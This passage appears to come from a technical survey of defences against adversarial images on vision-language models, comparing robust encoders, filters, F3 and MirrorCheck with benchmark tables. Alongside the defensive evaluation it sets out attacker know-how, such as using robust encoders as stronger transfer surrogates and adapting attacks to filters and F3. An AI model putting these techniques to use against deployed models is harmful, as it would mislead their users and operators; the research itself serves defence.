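Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity, arguing that ordinary distances distinguish poorly between high-dimensional vectors. Their method also uses the encoder in training, rather than a frozen original, to produce the clean embedding as well as the attacked one. The loss falls as the two embeddings become more similar, so an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would minimise it. To prevent this, the method holds one embedding fixed while adjusting the other, then reverses the roles.

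In the Sim-CLIP tests on LLaVA-1.5 with an attack budget of 4, the caption score was 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE-4. Schlarmann and colleagues had measured 40.9 for FARE-4, about half as much, which suggests that the attack in the Sim-CLIP tests was much weaker.

A weak attack can reduce an undefended model's score to almost zero and still make a defence look more than twice as good as it is, as results on OpenFlamingo show. Hossain and Imteaj report scores of 67.9 and 56.1 for FARE-4 at budgets of 2 and 4. Schlarmann and colleagues got 67.9 and 55.6 with an older attack, but only 30.4 and 21.7 with their newer combination of attacks. The choice of attack made little difference on the undefended model, which scored 2.9 and 1.1 at a budget of 4.

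When trained with a budget of 4, Sim-CLIP also resisted all 100 attempts to force an exact sentence at that budget, but so did FARE-4 and TeCoA-4. This test also used an end-to-end attack.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) compared these encoders with others under a stronger end-to-end attack. FARE and Sim-CLIP make a finished encoder more robust with a short round of extra training. Malik and colleagues added large encoders that other researchers had trained against attacks from the start, first on web-scale data and then on ImageNet, and trained LLaVA with them in place so that the rest of the model could adapt.

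| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1% |
| FARE-4 | 117.3 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4% |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 106.8 | 50.6 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 24.9% |
| Robust-LLaVA, largest encoder | 110.4 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3% |

Sim-CLIP had no advantage over FARE on captions, although it did slightly better on some sets of questions. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026) also reports a higher caption score for FARE, 67.2 against 60.7 for Sim-CLIP at a budget of 4. Several of the paper's Sim-CLIP scores are identical to those from Malik and colleagues, so the two comparisons aren't fully independent.

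Robust-LLaVA kept more of its caption score at a budget of 8 than FARE did at 4. But it lacks FARE's main convenience, because developers have to retrain the chat model, and it is much worse at reading text in photographs than LLaVA with the original CLIP. The experiment also changed the encoder's size, its training and the language model's adaptation at the same time, so it's unclear which helped most.

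Before building the model, Malik and colleagues tested which robust encoders could work with CLIP's text encoder after a single matrix converted their output. Small encoders lost much of their robustness in the conversion, but large ones kept it. This suggests scale matters, though the large encoders also had far more varied training data.

More recent work has returned to replacing only the encoder. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and uses it in LLaVA for every task. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines several robust encoders, partly because each one is less robust to attacks with a larger budget than it was trained on. In that study, a FARE encoder correctly classified 70.6% of clean images, 44.6% of images attacked with a budget of 2, and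 18.6% of those attacked with a budget of 4, which it was not trained on. Attacks on commercial models usually use a budget of 16.

Hossain and Imteaj have also used their encoder to defend against jailbreak images. In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), they suggest that it works partly by obscuring the gradients an attacker needs. If so, there is reason for caution, because an attacker can often approximate a hidden gradient, or create the image using another model and transfer it.

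### Robust encoders make better surrogates

A robust encoder can also help an attacker. Mei and colleagues computed their untargeted patch-token attack on the original CLIP and on versions of TeCoA and FARE trained with a budget of 4, then tested the images on other models. The table shows caption scores, where lower means a stronger attack. The attack budget was 8 for the two versions of LLaVA and 16 for the other models.

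| Victim | Unaltered | Computed on CLIP | Computed on TeCoA | Computed on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 25.1 | 48.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 96.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.2 | 102.7 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images computed on FARE lowered mPLUG-Owl2's score by about a third and Qwen-VL's by about a quarter, while those computed on the original CLIP barely affected either model. On MiniGPT-4, the FARE images lowered the score by 91%, compared with 43% for the CLIP images. The original CLIP was the better surrogate only for a victim that used the same encoder.

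Mei and colleagues suggest that ordinary CLIP is easy to fool with superficial changes that don't work on other encoders. A robust encoder ignores such changes, so the optimiser has to make larger changes to the features that carry meaning, which also affect other encoders. As evidence, they report that attacks computed on FARE moved CLIP's tokens a long way, while attacks computed on CLIP hardly moved FARE's. M-Attack's random crops may help for a similar reason.

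LLaVA with FARE is less robust to encoder-only attacks than the direct attack on FARE suggests. That attack left a caption score of 48.6, but images computed on TeCoA reduced the score to 25.1. An attacker with full access to FARE could also have used the TeCoA images, so the direct attack had not found the worst case.

Schlarmann and colleagues have published their robust encoders, which give some protection to anyone who installs one. Attackers can also use these encoders as better surrogates when they target systems that keep an ordinary encoder. Withholding the weights would probably not help much, because the training takes little compute and needs only public images. A developer deciding whether to adopt a robust encoder should assume that attackers already have one.

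These transfer results are for untargeted attacks, so they don't show that robust surrogates would make a commercial model describe the attacker's chosen picture more often. Testing this would be a natural next step for an attacker. Mei and colleagues regard transfer from robust encoders as an unsolved problem for defenders.

### Filters on commercial models

A filter changes the image before the model receives it and is meant to destroy the perturbation without damaging the picture. It can be used with any model and needs no access to the encoder. Jia and colleagues tested six filters against IAU-FOA, their attack that matches groups of patches, and against two older attacks. The table gives the average targeted success of the attacks on six commercial models, with 100 image pairs per model.

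| Filter | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Colour depth cut to 4 bits | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median of each 3 × 3 block | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

ComDefend and DISCO are neural networks trained to clean images. DISCO was the strongest filter, but the simple median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood, did almost as well. JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's success rate by only about five percentage points.

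Reducing the colour depth also did little, probably because much of the perturbation survives the rounding. With 4 bits, each colour channel has 16 levels, about 17 apart on the scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel value that has moved by the full budget of 16 almost always rounds to a different level.

The newer attack, IAU-FOA, also withstood the filters better. DISCO cut M-Attack-V2's success by more than half but IAU-FOA's by less than a third. IAU-FOA optimises its images under changes of exposure and colour, which may have made them less sensitive to other kinds of processing.

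Jia and colleagues tested images made without regard to the filters, so they did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker who expected a median filter could apply it to the image at every step of the optimisation, as IAU-FOA already does with brightness changes. The success rates also measure only whether the model described the target. A model that no longer describes the target may still misdescribe the original picture, and a filter strong enough to remove the perturbation may also remove details that an honest user asks about.

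### F3: adding noise to restore attention

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, used the chat model itself to guide the cleaning of attacked images. The attention weights linking the first token of its reply to the image tokens differed clearly between attacked and clean images. Adding random noise to an attacked image rarely corrected the answer, but it moved these weights slightly back towards those of the clean image.

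F3 uses that shift as a signpost, in three steps:

1. Reference: add random noise of up to 16 to each pixel value and record the model's attention.
2. Direction: compute which way each pixel value should move to bring the attention for the original upload closer to this reference.
3. Correction: move the pixel values that way by up to 32, with larger moves where the gradient is larger.

An image cleaned with F3 looks noisier than the attacked one. On 1,000 questions about photographs, an end-to-end attack lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy from 76.0% to 24.9%, and F3 raised it to 54.7%. On unattacked images, F3 lowered accuracy to 63.3%. A service that can't tell which images are attacked would have to apply F3 to all of them. With these results, that would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of uploads were attacked, though preventing a deliberate error may be worth more than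 preventing an ordinary one.

DiffPure, an older method that cleans images with a diffusion model, recovered more accuracy than F3 in the same kind of test (61.6% against 52.5%), but it made answering about 50 times slower, while F3 made it about four times slower. In another test, on questions about ImageNet pictures, DiffPure reduced accuracy on clean images from 81.5% to 62.3%, and F3 reduced it to 72.8%.

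Zhang and colleagues tested F3 against an adaptive attack with a budget of 8, and ran the same kind of test on three simpler filters. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters answered 76.2% of the questions correctly on clean images.

| Defence | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Super-resolution | 26.6% |
| JPEG compression | 33.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 43.1% |
| F3 | 60.2% |

The poor result for JPEG shows how badly a fixed filter can do against an informed attacker with access to the model. F3 did much better, but its test used only 20 optimisation steps, with ten random samples at each. Part of F3's correction also depends only on the sign of a gradient, which ordinary optimisation can't differentiate through. An attacker who used more steps and a smooth approximation of the sign function might do better. The attacks in these tests aimed to produce wrong answers, and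 Zhang and colleagues left jailbreaks out, so the results don't show how well F3 would remove a chosen target picture.

### MirrorCheck: drawing the caption

A detector is meant to identify altered images rather than repair them. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) relies on the mismatch between an altered picture and its false description. The model captions the uploaded image, a text-to-image generator makes a new picture from the caption, and image encoders compare the two pictures. If an altered photograph of a cat gets the caption "a racing car", the generated picture shows a car and the similarity is low. MirrorCheck flags any upload whose similarity to the generated picture falls below a threshold.

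An embedding-matching attack has already made the cat resemble a racing car to at least one encoder, so the comparison would show no mismatch if it used that encoder. Fares and colleagues therefore choose the encoders at random from a larger collection and add a little random noise to the encoders' weights each time. They also choose the generator at random.

MirrorCheck tests its detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would be right half the time. Against the 2023 attacks by Zhao and colleagues, the randomised version classified 93% to 99% of images correctly when the target model was UniDiffuser, BLIP or BLIP-2. Under a different attack, it reached 85% with LLaVA and 81% with OpenFlamingo. With MiniGPT-4, it reached only 67%, while three competing detectors reached 85% against the same attack.

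Even 95% accuracy would be too low for screening ordinary uploads. If one image in 1,000 were altered and the detector misclassified 5% of both altered and clean images, then among 100,000 images it would flag 95 of the 100 altered ones and 4,995 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The full procedure also takes about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds with a slightly less accurate setting.

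Fares and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on MirrorCheck with full access to the victim model, the generators and all the encoders. The attacker can't compute a gradient through the words of a caption, so the attack replaced that step with a small trained network. It tried to produce the target caption while raising the similarity score, averaging over the detector's random choices. MirrorCheck's accuracy was above 98% with seven or more encoders.

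This result is weak evidence because the test used only ten pairs of images. The accuracy was also higher than the 91% to 92% that MirrorCheck had reached on the same victim against the ordinary transfer attack, with similar numbers of encoders. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so a good adaptive attack should never be easier to detect. Either ten pairs were too few to measure the difference, or the optimisation did not work well for both goals at once.

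MirrorCheck may also work less well against newer attacks than against those of 2023. M-Attack and its successors try to make an altered image resemble the target under as many encoders as possible, and most of the detector's encoders belong to the CLIP family that these attacks use as surrogates. An attack that transfers better should therefore make the upload match the false drawing under more of those encoders. Attacks that replace a single object pose a different difficulty, because if the caption reports a baseball instead of an apple among the books and pencils, the drawing will still resemble most of the photograph.
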